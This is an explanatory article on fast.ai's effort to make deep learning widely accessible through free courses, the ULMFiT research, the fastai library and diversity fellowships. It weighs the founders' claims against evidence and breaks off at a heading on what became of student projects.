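# fast.ai's plan to open deep learning to everyone, and how it led to the defence of open models

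## What fast.ai set out to do, and why

fast.ai is a small research, software and teaching group that Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas founded in 2016. Howard is an Australian entrepreneur with a philosophy degree and no formal technical education. Thomas has a doctorate in mathematics and had worked as a data scientist. The two are married. The group is best known for a free online course, *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, which by the founders' account has had hundreds of thousands of students, and for a free software library called fastai. Both follow from a theory of change, meaning an account of how an organisation expects its activities to bring about the result it wants. The founders thought that deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, would do the most good and concentrate the least power if people outside elite laboratories could apply it to problems they already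 knew.

### Neural networks, weights and transfer learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in anything a computer can store as numbers, such as the pixels of a chest X-ray, passes those numbers through layers that multiply and combine them, and outputs an answer, such as the probability of tuberculosis. In "deep" learning, the network has many layers.

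A network with random weights gives useless answers, so training adjusts the weights. A program runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the loss L, a single number that measures how wrong the network was. For each weight w, it then works out how L would change if w rose slightly, and adjusts w to reduce L: new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps the network may be good at the task, though nobody has written down a rule for what tuberculosis looks like. Any rule it has learned is in the weights, so anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model.

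In Scale Events' *fast.ai* (2021), a recorded conversation between the two founders, Howard said that neural networks are special because in theory they can model any function. The theory covers what a large enough network could represent, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights or that anyone has enough data. Howard had encountered this gap between theory and practice in the 1990s, when he worked with neural networks at a retail bank, using about $2 million of hardware and an entire bank's records. The results were promising, but few others could have repeated the work, and he set the technique aside for about fifteen years.

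Transfer learning makes the gap much smaller. The University of Virginia's *Transfer Learning* defines it as taking a model that has already learned one task from plenty of data and adapting it to a similar one, so that nobody has to start again from random weights. A network trained on millions of ordinary photographs already has weights that respond to edges, textures and shapes, and a radiologist with a modest collection of scans can start from those. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues the training, often briefly, on the smaller collection. In an interview titled *Rachel Thomas*, Thomas singled out transfer learning because it lets people with small datasets use deep learning at all. The whole plan depends on this, because there would be little point in teaching a farmer to train a model if every useful one needed Google's data and machines.

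### What the founders had seen

Before fast.ai, Howard founded Enlitic, a company that applied deep learning to medical diagnosis. Howard (2016) explained in *Launching fast.ai* that he started Enlitic because four billion people had no access to modern diagnostics and training enough doctors would take about 300 years. He thought deep learning could make doctors ten times as productive and close the gap in five to ten years. (Thomas gave the 300-year figure for Nigeria alone in her interview, so it is best read as a rough estimate.) After two years as chief executive, he was just as convinced of the technology but much less impressed with the tools. Training a model was slow manual work with unreliable results even for the best practitioners, who often could not tell until the end whether it would succeed. No mature software existed to check that the set-up suited the data.

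Before that he had spent eight years in management consulting, where he worked with hundreds of specialists in dozens of industries and saw them solve problems inventively with whatever tools they knew. He reasoned that if deep learning became one of those tools, they would not need a company like Enlitic to come to them.

Thomas was motivated partly by how hard it was to enter the field and partly by who was already in it. Around 2013 she read that a team led by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had won a drug discovery contest with a last-minute entry. She wanted to learn the method but found mostly theoretical mathematics and little of the code needed to build anything. In the Scale Events conversation she recalled wondering how hard it must be for most people if someone with her training struggled this much. She had also met a good deal of sexism during her doctorate, had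 moved to the technology industry hoping for better, and found workplaces there that drove many people out. The people who could use deep learning had often studied with the same handful of advisers at a few universities. Howard added that many of them were friends and were working on social networks, advertising and photo sharing. Hardly anyone seemed to be working on disaster resilience or access to water.

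Their picture of deep learning education in 2016 was slightly off, because free material did exist. A reading list on cur.at includes Hugo Larochelle's video lectures from 2013, Stanford's course on image recognition and an online book by Michael Nielsen, but it is for readers who are "comfortable with the prerequisites". The founders could not find a general course for people who could code but had no advanced mathematics. Some in the field thought there should not be one. Howard remembered complaints that the course would give people "ideas above their station", since critics thought they could do nothing useful without a graduate background in mathematics.

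### The theory, premise by premise

Most of the links in the founders' argument are claims of fact, and could turn out to be wrong.

fast.ai's reasoning started with domain experts, people who know a field such as medicine or farming well, whether or not they have training in machine learning. In the launch post, Howard wrote that only domain experts fully understand which problems in their field matter most, have access to the data, and know the constraints on putting a solution to work. Thomas (2017), in *Diversity Crisis in AI, 2017 edition*, wrote that fast.ai would therefore teach deep learning to people who already knew and cared about a problem, instead of following the traditional approach of giving the problem to an AI expert. The evidence at that point was Howard's consulting experience and the requests for help the founders received nearly every day, on subjects from mental illness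 to plant disease.

The word "only" is too strong. Hinton's team won the drug discovery contest that first caught Thomas's attention, and they were specialists in neural networks. But the organisers of such a contest have already chosen the question, gathered the data and decided what counts as success, which is the work Howard assigned to the domain expert. A project therefore needs expertise in the field, but that doesn't mean the expert must also train the model. Fast.ai's version of the claim would be weaker if teams that pair a machine learning specialist with, say, a clinician regularly did better than clinicians who had learned to code. It would also be weaker if many experts knew the problem but could not get at the data, as may well be true of a nurse in a large hospital.

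Thomas also argued that a small group of similar people will choose a narrow set of problems and overlook the harm their systems do to others. She counted 44 men and 3 women at Google Brain, then Google's main deep learning group, with over 70% of the staff white. Alongside these figures she listed failures: Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas, and Google's Word2Vec, a tool that represents words as numbers, had produced the analogy that man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. The failures were real, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, because Word2Vec picked up its stereotypes from text and would have done so whoever ran it. Whether a more varied team would have noticed sooner is an open question. The claim about choice of problems is easier to test, by looking at what people from unusual backgrounds build once they have the skill. If most of them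 took jobs improving advertising systems, then employers would be choosing the problems, and the builders' backgrounds would matter less than Thomas supposed.

Howard also argued, in the Scale Events conversation, that people with capital get hold of a new technology first and use it to acquire more capital, so inequality rises at least for a while. The founders' example was the Industrial Revolution. Howard said median incomes fell for many decades, possibly a hundred years, and people went hungry. Thomas added that children worked twelve-hour days in factories. They concluded that access to deep learning had to spread before the advantage became entrenched.

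That conclusion depends on what is scarce. A free course can give more people the skill to do deep learning, but it can't give them data centres. In 2016 skill did look scarce. Howard (2016), in *A unique path to deep learning expertise*, put the going rate in Bay Area acquisitions at $5 million to $10 million per deep learning expert. Ten years later, Thomas (2026), in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, wrote that the few billionaires who run the top AI laboratories "hold more power than ever before". This is one founder's judgement, and it doesn't show what would have happened without the courses, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that spreading the skill would be enough.

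Opening deep learning to everyone also makes it available to careless and malicious people. Whether the good uses outweigh the bad is a judgment that evidence can inform but not settle. The founders' early response was to teach ethics within the technical course, and they made it the third chapter of their textbook so that nobody could treat it as an appendix.

### From four steps to a loop

In the launch post of October 2016 Howard listed what "democratising deep learning" would take:

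1. Fix the shortage of data scientists who know deep learning.
2. Create highly automated tools for training models.
3. Build software that gives insight into how training is going and why a model produces its results.
4. Develop "role model" applications in areas that make poor use of deep learning.

The middle two clearly reflect lessons from Enlitic. The founders started with the first because they could begin it immediately, with an evening course at the University of San Francisco.

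By 2021 the list had become a cycle, which Howard and Thomas described in the Scale Events conversation. They teach a course using the best software and methods available, and watch where students get stuck. They then research those obstacles and build the results into software, so that they have less to explain in the next course and students can do more by the end of it. A community of students, mostly online, helps people through the course and brings the methods into their own fields. Howard thought the community was critical, because a domain expert is often the only person at work interested in deep learning.

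The founders first asked whether people without a mathematics doctorate could do useful work with deep learning, and where the methods fell short. Students soon published papers and started companies, which convinced Howard that they could. He also found that almost nothing except recognising objects in images was practical outside academia. Language was an obvious gap, so he tried transfer learning on text, although the language researchers he asked advised against it. This led to a method called ULMFiT, and the software that followed let users reproduce its published results with a script of about a dozen lines.

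The cycle has no separate step for developing model applications, which the group had planned in 2016 to do itself. By 2021 it was relying on its students to supply them.

Howard's goal was deep learning software that a person could pick up in half an hour, with no code and next to no teaching. In *Jeremy Howard*, an interview for the podcast Gradient Dissent, he called having to teach about 140 hours of material "a failure". Most people in the world cannot code and have no data centre or huge dataset, so deep learning would be accessible only when it needed none of these. He compared the software he wanted to the internet, which his mother used every day at 80 without knowing anything about its protocols. Thomas compared it to spreadsheets, which people in every trade use while their expertise stays in the trade. Both founders thought in 2021 that this was many years away. Even with such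 software, Howard expected users to need a few basic ideas, such as that a model learns only from the data it gets and generally fails on patterns it has never seen.

### "Uncool", and self-funded

The group's slogan is "making neural nets uncool again". In *Making neural nets uncool again*, Howard said the aim was to broaden the technique's appeal beyond the academic elites who dominated the research, not to make it go out of fashion. The founders explain on fast.ai's *About* page that being cool is about being exclusive. They want to include people who use uncool programming languages and Windows computers, have small and obscure datasets, and perhaps did not go to Stanford.

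The same thinking shaped how fast.ai was funded. Howard says in *What on earth is going on with AI?* that he and Thomas used their own savings, avoided commercial activity and refused grants so that they could be truly independent. The courses and software were free and carried no advertising. This arrangement gave them unusual freedom to criticise large companies, but it also limited the effort to what two people could afford, and few who share their aims could copy it.

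### fast.ai today

In December 2023 Howard changed his method by launching a for-profit research and development company, Answer.AI, with Eric Ries, the author of *The Lean Startup*, and $10 million from the venture capital firm Decibel. In *A new old kind of R&D lab*, Howard (2023) wrote that the company shared fast.ai's mission of making AI more accessible, and would pursue it by building useful products on existing models and earning money from them. It would not try to build artificial general intelligence. He argued that over a long enough time profit and social benefit are "entirely aligned", which is a large assumption, especially from someone who had spent seven years giving his work away. Capital Brief's *Google AI leads among latest investors in Australian AI pioneer's new startup* reported a further $8 million in 2024 from individual investors, including Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals,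 who led work on Google's Gemini models.

fast.ai joined Answer.AI in November 2024. Howard (2024), in *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, gave the reason: making AI accessible used to mean teaching people to train their own models, and now large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had opened it to people who knew nothing about training. He compared this to the iPhone, which put the internet in the hands of people who had never heard of its protocols. It is almost the same comparison he had used in 2021 for fast.ai's own end goal. Something close to that goal had arrived, then, but much of it came from the large companies whose control over the technology had worried the founders in the first place, and a person who types into ChatGPT has the use of a model without holding its weights.

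The group's newer course, *How to Solve It With Code*, therefore teaches people to work with such models by writing a line or two at a time and checking each suggestion, so that they understand what they have made. It runs on the company's own platform, Solveit. The first cohort had 1,000 students, according to *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue* (2025). One sign-up page for the course lists a price of $200, and another page lists $500.

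Thomas left AI in 2023, burnt out from arguing against companies with far more money and reach, and took a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. In August 2026 she announced that she had joined Answer.AI to work on AI in education, where she thinks most current products are terrible. She accepted most of her friends' objections to AI, but wrote that she came back to work out how to use it in ways that protect human creativity, autonomy and problem-solving. She argued that the biggest companies have made their vision of AI look like the only option, but that they do not own the technology. She also listed the questions she thinks AI's future depends on, starting with whether open source will be protected.

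## How the free courses, research and software lower the barriers

### Teaching from the top down

fast.ai students train a complete, working model in the first lesson, and later lessons explain how it works, down to the arithmetic. The founders call this top-down teaching. Most technical courses go in the opposite order. Students learn calculus, linear algebra and probability, then the theory of neural networks, and build something only at the end, so those who drop out early may never build anything.

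Thomas set out the reasons in October 2016, drawing on two critics of ordinary schooling. Paul Lockhart, a mathematician who became a schoolteacher, imagined a world where children study musical notation for over a decade before anyone lets them play or hear music. He thought schools teach mathematics in much the same way, with years of drill before the rewarding part, which most pupils quit before reaching. David Perkins, an education professor at Harvard, coined "elementitis" for the habit of teaching every element before letting anyone combine them. He would rather start with "the whole game", as in baseball, where children know what the game looks like before they do batting practice, so they know what the practice is for.

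Thomas saw the same problem in deep learning, where several of the few available resources began with theorems and the Hessian (a table of second derivatives that describes how a function curves). She had taught calculus at university and had nothing against it, but thought it was a poor introduction to deep learning. Her own education had also made her suspicious of this kind of teaching. She did very well in problem sets and exams but struggled in her doctoral research, where nobody gave her neatly formed problems. A doctor or farmer with a pile of unsorted photographs similarly starts without a neatly formed problem.

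### From a bird classifier to matrix multiplication

The first course opened with a model that told cats from dogs. In the 2022 version of *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, Howard trains a model about five minutes into the first lesson and only explains the teaching method ten minutes later. The model decides whether a photograph shows a bird:

1. The program downloads photographs with and without birds, throws out broken files and shrinks the rest to a standard size.
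2. It sets aside a fifth of them, so that it can check the model on pictures the model has not trained on.
3. It loads a small network that someone else has already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.
4. It fine-tunes this network on the new photographs, in a few passes.
5. The student gives it a picture and gets back the probability that it shows a bird.

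This is an easy problem, but students can change the search words to build a classifier for something they care about. In *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2019* (2019), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that after one lesson he had built a model to tell bobcats from cougars. He had thought deep learning always needed a huge amount of data.

In later lessons, students replace the ready-made pieces with their own. By the end of part one, they have written their own training loop, the repeated cycle of measuring the loss and adjusting the weights. For part two, Howard (2022) promised in *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion* to start with matrix multiplication and build up to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Students write backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through the layers to compute the derivative of the loss, ∂L/∂w, for every weight. They also practise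 reading research papers and turning them into code, according to the *Part 2 overview*.

Even part two of the course begins with a quick run-through of how to use Stable Diffusion before students build it. A student's notes, *Practical Deep Learning For Coders 2022, Lesson 9* (2022), label part two "(Im)practical" because its details are essential for research but unnecessary for using the models. Domain experts can therefore stop after part one, or sooner.

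### One turn of the loop: ULMFiT

The first course was weak on text, and Howard's response is the clearest example of how fast.ai meant its cycle of teaching, research and software to work.

Howard started with a language model, which at its simplest predicts the next word in a text. It needs no human labelling, because the next word is already in the text. Howard suspected that good predictions would require a good deal of knowledge. In *What on earth is going on with AI?* he gives the example of a sentence about legislation signed in 1956 by a US president, which a model can complete reliably only if it has learned something about presidents and dates. He trained a model on Wikipedia overnight, on a single gaming graphics card, and fine-tuned it on film reviews. It classified reviews as positive or negative more accurately than any published system. Sebastian Ruder, a doctoral student in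 Ireland, saw Howard present this in a lesson and offered to help turn it into a paper. Ruder then did many of the experiments and most of the writing.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, called the method ULMFiT. It has three stages:

1. **General training.** A three-layer network learns to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. This is the most expensive stage, but one group can do it once for everyone.
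2. **Fine-tuning on the target text.** The same network continues to predict words, now in film reviews or whatever the task involves. This stage needs no labels either.
3. **Fine-tuning the classifier.** Two new layers turn the network's output into a decision, such as positive or negative, and training continues on labelled examples.

The network is an LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. In the later stages, training on a small dataset can erase what the network learned from the large one. Howard and Ruder reduced this risk by changing the lower layers, which hold the most general knowledge, more slowly than the upper ones, dividing the learning rate by 2.6 at each layer down. They also raised the learning rate briefly at the start and then lowered it slowly. In the third stage, they first trained only the last layer, then added one more layer with each pass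 through the data. On film reviews, the error rate was 5.00% with all these precautions, compared with 6.87% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole classifier.

They compared ULMFiT with the best earlier systems on six standard datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Best earlier error | ULMFiT error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film reviews, positive or negative | 5.9% | 4.6% | 22% |
| TREC-6 | Type of question | 3.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
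| AG | News topic | 6.57% | 5.01% | 24% |
| DBpedia | Topic | 0.84% | 0.80% | 5% |
| Yelp, two classes | Business reviews | 2.64% | 2.16% | 18% |
| Yelp, five classes | Business reviews | 30.58% | 29.98% | 2% |

The 18–24% reduction that the abstract gives for "the majority of datasets" holds for only three of the six. The TREC-6 gain was not statistically significant because the test set had only 500 questions.

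The results with few labels matter more for fast.ai's purposes. With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When its second stage also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the same 100 labelled reviews were enough to match a network trained from scratch on 10,000. This suits someone who has thousands of documents but only has time to label a few.

Other researchers broadly confirmed this. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reran the published code and got somewhat worse results. *The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets* (2019) applied the method to Dutch book reviews and found that it outperformed traditional classifiers when labels were scarce. Students on fast.ai's 2018 course built their own film review classifier.

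In later accounts, Howard has put the lesson in late 2016 and the paper in 2017. But the paper appeared in January 2018. The lesson used AWD-LSTM, the network the method starts from. Stephen Merity and colleagues described that network in August 2017, so the lesson can hardly have taken place in 2016.

### Do today's language models descend from it?

In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe, Howard said that ULMFiT had the same three stages that developers now call pre-training, mid-training and post-training. He called it the "first or second" work of its kind. He said that Andrew Dai had fine-tuned a language model earlier but had missed the importance of starting from general text.

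OpenAI's own account supports much of this. When it introduced the first GPT model in 2018, OpenAI wrote that the work built on the approach of Dai and Quoc Le and "also extends ULMFiT". In the paper on that model, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues named the same two works as the closest to their own. They replaced the LSTM with a transformer, which handles longer stretches of text, and showed that the approach worked on many more tasks, including answering questions. Later models kept the transformer, which fast.ai had no part in developing.

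OpenAI also traced its approach to its own earlier experiments on sentiment, so it might well have arrived at GPT without Howard. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder presented ULMFiT as one of several works behind the same shift, along with OpenAI's model and ELMo. ULMFiT is therefore a documented ancestor of GPT, but one of several. Howard overstates the case when he writes that GPT and BERT, a Google model, dispensed with fine-tuning, since the first GPT's main results came from it.

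Howard's general training took one graphics card about eight hours, while OpenAI's took eight cards a month, or roughly 700 times as many card-hours. Howard said in the same interview that only one person has to train a really big model and "the rest of us can all fine tune it". But the rest can only do so if whoever trained the model releases the weights, as OpenAI did with the first GPT.

### ImageNet for $40

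In 2018 fast.ai also tried to show that outsiders could compete on speed by entering DAWNBench, a contest to train networks to a set accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible. That spring, fast.ai and some of its students trained a network on ImageNet in about three hours on one rented machine. Google won the overall speed category in about half an hour, using a cluster of its own chips that the public could not use.

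In August, *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) reported a faster result. Howard worked with Andrew Shaw, a former student, and Yaroslav Bulatov of the US Defense Department's innovation unit. They rented 16 Amazon machines with a total of 128 processors, the same number Google had used, and reached 93% accuracy in 18 minutes. That was 40% faster than Google's contest entry, and Howard put the cost at around $40.

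Much of the gain came from simple ideas. The team trained on small images first and larger ones later, so the network processed many pictures quickly while it was still making crude mistakes. They also stopped cropping rectangular photographs to squares when testing the model, which cut the time to reach the target by 23%. Other techniques came from researchers at Google and Tencent, and NVIDIA's software handled the communication between processors.

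The $40 price of the 18-minute run probably reflects Amazon's discount of around 70% on spare machines. Without the discount, the run would have cost nearly $120. The same discount probably explains why Howard advertised fast.ai's earlier entry at $25 while DAWNBench's organisers recorded $72.50. Neither the $40 nor the $120 includes the experiments that came before the successful run, but a small laboratory could still afford it.

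Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, had said that "advantages accrue to people with big computers". Howard replied that people had claimed for 25 years that big results need big computers, and that "it's never been true, and there's no reason that will change". As evidence he listed widely used ideas, such as dropout and the LSTM, that didn't take a large machine to invent. This is a fair point about ideas but a much weaker one about who ends up with the best model, because anyone with more machines can use the same ideas. Tencent, for example, had already trained on ImageNet in under seven minutes with 2,048 processors. ImageNet is also a fixed target, so clever methods keep making it cheaper to reach, whereas developers of language models can keep spending to get better models.

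### A library with several depths

fast.ai put what it learned into the fastai library. Howard and Gugger (2020), in *fastai*, explained that other libraries forced a choice between quick development and flexibility. They wanted both, so they built the library in layers on top of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks.

The top layer is for beginners and for people who want to apply existing methods. Howard and Gugger's example identifies pets in photographs, and the complete program has five commands. The first loads the library and the second downloads the pictures. The third specifies where the labels are, how to resize the images and how to vary them during training. The fourth fetches a network trained on ImageNet and replaces its final part with one for the new categories. The fifth trains the network, which takes a couple of minutes on one graphics card. The program for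 classifying text looks much the same.

A user who wants something unusual can work at a lower layer without rewriting everything. The middle layer lets people insert their own code at any point in training, to inspect or change the data, the model or the way the weights update. The next layer down has basic components from which a researcher can write a new training algorithm in four or five lines, and PyTorch is beneath that. The layers follow the order of the course, so students can keep using the same software as they learn more. Howard and Gugger say the library let them reproduce recent research papers in a couple of hours each.

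The top layer also makes decisions that a beginner might get wrong or not know about. For instance, it sets aside validation data by default, so a user is less likely to judge a model on examples it was trained on. But the default split doesn't suit all data. If a hospital has several scans of each patient, a random split will put scans of the same patient in both the training and validation sets and make the model look better than it is. A clinician who has been taught what validation data is for may be more likely than a programmer to notice this, which is a reason to teach domain experts.

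### How many people took the course

The figure of hundreds of thousands of students comes from the founders themselves. Howard gave it for the first course alone in the Scale Events conversation, without explaining how they counted. People who watch a video also don't necessarily finish the course. The 2018 edition asked for about ten hours a week over seven weeks, and many who started must have dropped out, as people generally do from free online courses. There seems to be no public figure for how many finished.

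Course completion may be the wrong measure, because Howard thought many people needed only three lessons to make a reasonable start. The most useful figure would be the number of students who then trained a model on their own data and put it to use, but nobody appears to have counted them.

The *Lesson 1 official topic* thread on fast.ai's forum shows that beginners were still starting the 2022 lessons in 2026. Some ran into software errors, and one could not find the exercise that the printed textbook describes. Free courses still need someone to maintain them, because these small problems most affect beginners, who are least able to fix them.

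### The dispute over teaching order

Some of the field's early hostility to the course was about the order of teaching. Critics said that running a ready-made model in the first lesson was "dumbing it down". The founders replied that these critics had looked only at the beginning. Each lesson went into lower-level detail, and by the end fast.ai was one of the few courses to teach how a computer carries out backpropagation efficiently. In 2017 the class was implementing new papers as researchers published them.

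Skycak, in *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*, makes a better argument for the other side. He thinks students should choose their goal from the top down but learn from the bottom up. Someone who meets backpropagation without knowing calculus has to ask what the symbols mean, then why the derivatives multiply, and each answer raises another question. In effect they are designing their own course in a subject they don't know, so it will have gaps they can't see. Skycak expects most people to give up at this point, and thinks the rest would have learned the material sooner from a well-ordered course. In his reading of the research on learning, projects are good for combining knowledge but overwhelm people who are new to the material.

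He is building a rival course, and his main evidence is the success of high school students he has taught, one of whom won $250,000 in a national science competition. fast.ai similarly points to impressive students who may well have succeeded under any method. No study seems to have assigned comparable students to the two approaches and tested what they could do afterwards.

The disagreement is largely about what students are supposed to become. Skycak wants them to be able to read research papers and adapt methods to new uses, which is hard to do without the mathematics. A farmer who wants to sort pictures of diseased leaves can do a lot without it. A reader who wrote to Skycak had left high school early, become a software engineer and started with fast.ai. The course showed him that he needed more mathematics, so he went back to algebra and worked up through calculus and statistics. He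 concluded that people need both approaches, in an order that depends on their weaknesses. His case fits Perkins's theory well, since taking the course gave him a reason to practise, but it also fits Skycak's, since he then learned the mathematics from the bottom up.

### When AI writes the code

fast.ai's courses assumed about a year of programming experience. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Howard thought it might reduce the need for people to write code, which he called the biggest obstacle to the group's mission.

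By early 2026 he was much more worried. In his interview with Scarfe he compared AI coding to a slot machine. The user adjusts the prompt, which gives a feeling of control, then pulls the lever and sometimes wins. He credited the gambling comparison to Thomas. He said a model was typing perhaps 90% of his own code, but this had not made him much more productive because typing was never the slow part. A study at his company had found only a "tiny uptick" in the software people shipped. He also thought that language models were bad at software engineering, the work of deciding what the pieces should be and how they fit together, and might always be. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his figures are a poor guide to what they can do now, and his prediction looks doubtful.

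Howard thinks people form lasting memories only when remembering is hard work. He studied Chinese for ten years, partly to learn about learning, using software that showed him each flashcard just before he would have forgotten it. The study was exhausting, and he says he still remembers his Chinese more than fifteen years later. If an AI system removes the effort from programming, it may remove the learning too, and a better system would remove more of it.

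Howard therefore thinks the benefits are uneven. People who can't code can now make the small apps they have in mind, and veterans like him can hand over some typing and research. He worries about people with two to twenty years' experience, because nobody knows whether they can become experts without writing code themselves. He saw part of the problem when he used AI to repair complex software that his company's product depends on. After two weeks it worked, but no one understood the new code, and he did not know whether to rely on it for the product.

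Jeremy Howard accepts some automation. At Enlitic, his medical company, software found possible nodules in lung scans so that radiologists could concentrate on judging whether they were malignant.

Solveit, the platform Howard's company built for its newer course, applies the same principle to programming. The person and the AI share a notebook, a document in which code runs in small pieces and each result appears underneath. Both can inspect the data and build tools for the other to use. The user keeps each piece small enough to understand, then combines pieces into something larger. Howard contrasts this with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, where a user can produce a whole folder of files without opening any of them. Scarfe objected that skilled people already use Claude Code in a careful, interactive way. Howard agreed that they could, but said a good tool should make this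 the natural way to work. He has a commercial interest in this view because he sells Solveit, and settling the matter would require comparing what users of each tool understand afterwards.

The aim has changed more than Howard acknowledges. In 2021 he wanted software that needed no code and almost no teaching, and now he wants tools that keep people working hard enough to learn. Top-down teaching always relied on students getting stuck, because a model that failed on their own data gave them a reason to find out how it worked. A coding agent can often fix the problem without the student learning this. That may suit someone who only wants to sort photographs of leaves, at least until they need to identify a disease that was not in the training photographs.

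## The fellowships and what practitioners built

Each new version of the fast.ai course began as an evening class at the University of San Francisco, and students who attended in person paid fees. Two fellowships let in people who might otherwise have had to wait for the free recordings. Diversity fellows attended in person for free or at a reduced fee, and international fellows joined for free by video and text chat.

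### From a few places to 864 invitations

In October 2016 fast.ai offered one diversity fellowship, open to women, people of colour and LGBTQ people. The university then paid for a second, and the founders added up to five international fellowships. Applicants sent a CV and a short description of the problem they wanted to work on. The first international fellow, Samar Haider, was a language researcher in Lahore who had been renting graphics processors with his own money to work on Urdu. He later collected more than 150 million words and word fragments of Urdu text.

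The second round was for part two of the course. Thomas (2017) explained in *Diversity and International Fellowships for Deep Learning Part 2* that applicants first had to finish part one, which took about 70 hours, and say what they had contributed to the student community. Veterans could now apply for the diversity places, and people with disabilities could apply from that summer. President Trump had just barred entry to the United States for people from several countries, and Thomas encouraged people from seven countries, including Iran, Syria and Yemen, to apply for the remote places.

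Thomas (2017) reports in *Deep Learning* that the international fellows in that round came from 15 countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Ivory Coast as well as Canada, Germany and France. Fellows had to watch live, and a class that started at 6.30 pm in California started at 3.30 am in Paris.

By autumn 2017, fast.ai was asking companies to sponsor diversity places at $1,500 each. More than 70 people applied, including senior engineers, start-up founders and a researcher who had published in *Nature*. In *New Opportunities For New Deep Learning Practitioners*, Thomas (2018) thanked Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Menlo Ventures, Domino Data Labs, two individuals and the university for the money. fast.ai could not sponsor visas or pay living costs, which favoured people who already lived near San Francisco.

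For part two in 2019, Howard dropped applications for the international fellowship. In a forum post, *Part 2 (2019) fellowship invitations*, he invited all 864 people whose contributions to fast.ai's forum had received more than ten "likes" in total. He also invited groups representing people under-represented in technology. The likes threshold rewarded people for helping each other, but it shut out newcomers. One of them asked when beginners would get a chance, and another member advised patience, since the recordings would be free from June.

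### Company money

The sponsorships complicate Howard's account of fast.ai as self-funded and free of grants. Most of the money seems to have paid students' fees, so the founders could fairly say they did not live on it. In *One year of deep learning* (2019), Sylvain Gugger, who took the course and later helped rebuild the fastai library, recalled that Howard also got Amazon Web Services to sponsor him as a research scientist at fast.ai. Amazon rents out computers for training models, so it had an obvious interest in more people training them.

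There is little sign that sponsorship softened fast.ai's criticism of its sponsors. In August 2018, seven months after thanking Facebook, Thomas listed it with Palantir and Google among the elite companies that had already done harm. But fast.ai did depend on companies to fund some of its students and at least one researcher.

### Would different people notice different problems?

When Thomas announced the first diversity place, she gave figures on women in AI. Women were 3 of the 35 people at Google Brain, 1 of 15 AI researchers at Stanford, and 14% of the 2015 attendees at NIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. By the following August, Google Brain had grown by 12 people but still had only 3 women.

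Thomas argued that there was no shortage of candidates, since more than 1,000 women were already active in machine learning. Google was retraining its engineers in AI, but only 3% of its technical staff were Black or Latino, so this would hardly change who did the work. Thomas also wrote that mathematics departments in the United States had driven many women out, so a course that required advanced mathematics would exclude them again. On this view, dropping the requirement probably did more for diversity than a few free fellowship places could.

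Thomas thought a narrow group would miss problems, though some of her examples of bias supported this better than others. Nikon cameras had wrongly flagged Asian people as blinking. A team with a few Asian engineers would very likely have caught this by taking pictures of each other. She also cited software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, which wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. In a talk that MIT Technology Review reported, she said more diverse teams could prevent such problems too.

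The court software is a harder case, because noticing the problem does not settle how to fix it. If the records show one group reoffending more often than another, an imperfect risk score cannot both mean the same chance of reoffending in each group and make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and a more varied team would still face that decision, though it might choose differently.

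Thomas also argued that diversity improves companies' financial results, but her evidence has since been weakened. She cited a study of 366 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that ethnically diverse ones were 35% more likely to perform well financially. McKinsey published several more studies like it. The accounting researchers Jeremiah Green and John Hand tested the claim in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*. They compared the ethnic diversity of executives at the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index in mid-2020 with the companies' results for 2015–2019. They found no statistically significant relation between diversity and profit margin, sales growth or any of four other financial measures.

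McKinsey's studies also measured profits over three or four years but counted executives only at the end, as Hand told Chicago Booth. If there is a link, it may be because successful companies had more time and money to spend on diversity. Green and Hand did not exactly repeat McKinsey's work, since they used American companies instead of its global sample. The lack of a correlation also does not show that diversity is bad for business. Even so, *Discernment matters even more* (2024) criticised McKinsey for strengthening its claim in 2023 after others had pointed out basic errors in the earlier studies.

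Thomas could not have known most of this in 2016, and her main argument does not depend on whether diverse executives raise profits. That question has little to do with whether an engineer notices that a camera fails on some faces. She also cited findings that teams with more women do better on tests of group intelligence, and that papers by diverse teams receive more citations. These findings are more relevant to her argument, but they are also correlations.

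### Ethics as part of getting a model to work

Both founders wanted ethics taught inside the technical course, and did not rely on a varied class to prevent harm. Thomas spent two years running a centre for data ethics at the University of San Francisco. In the Scale Events conversation, Howard said the ethical questions were closely tied to the practical ones, such as where a system needs a human involved and how to avoid feedback loops. The second chapter of their textbook covers putting a model into use, and the third covers ethics.

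Predictive policing, which worried Thomas in 2017, is an example of a feedback loop. Police who patrol one district heavily will record more crime there. A model trained on those records will recommend more patrols in the same district, which will produce more records that seem to confirm the prediction. A student who only checked the model's accuracy on held-back data might think it was working well, because the held-back records have the same bias. To see the fault, the student would have to ask how the police collected the data.

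### What became of the projects

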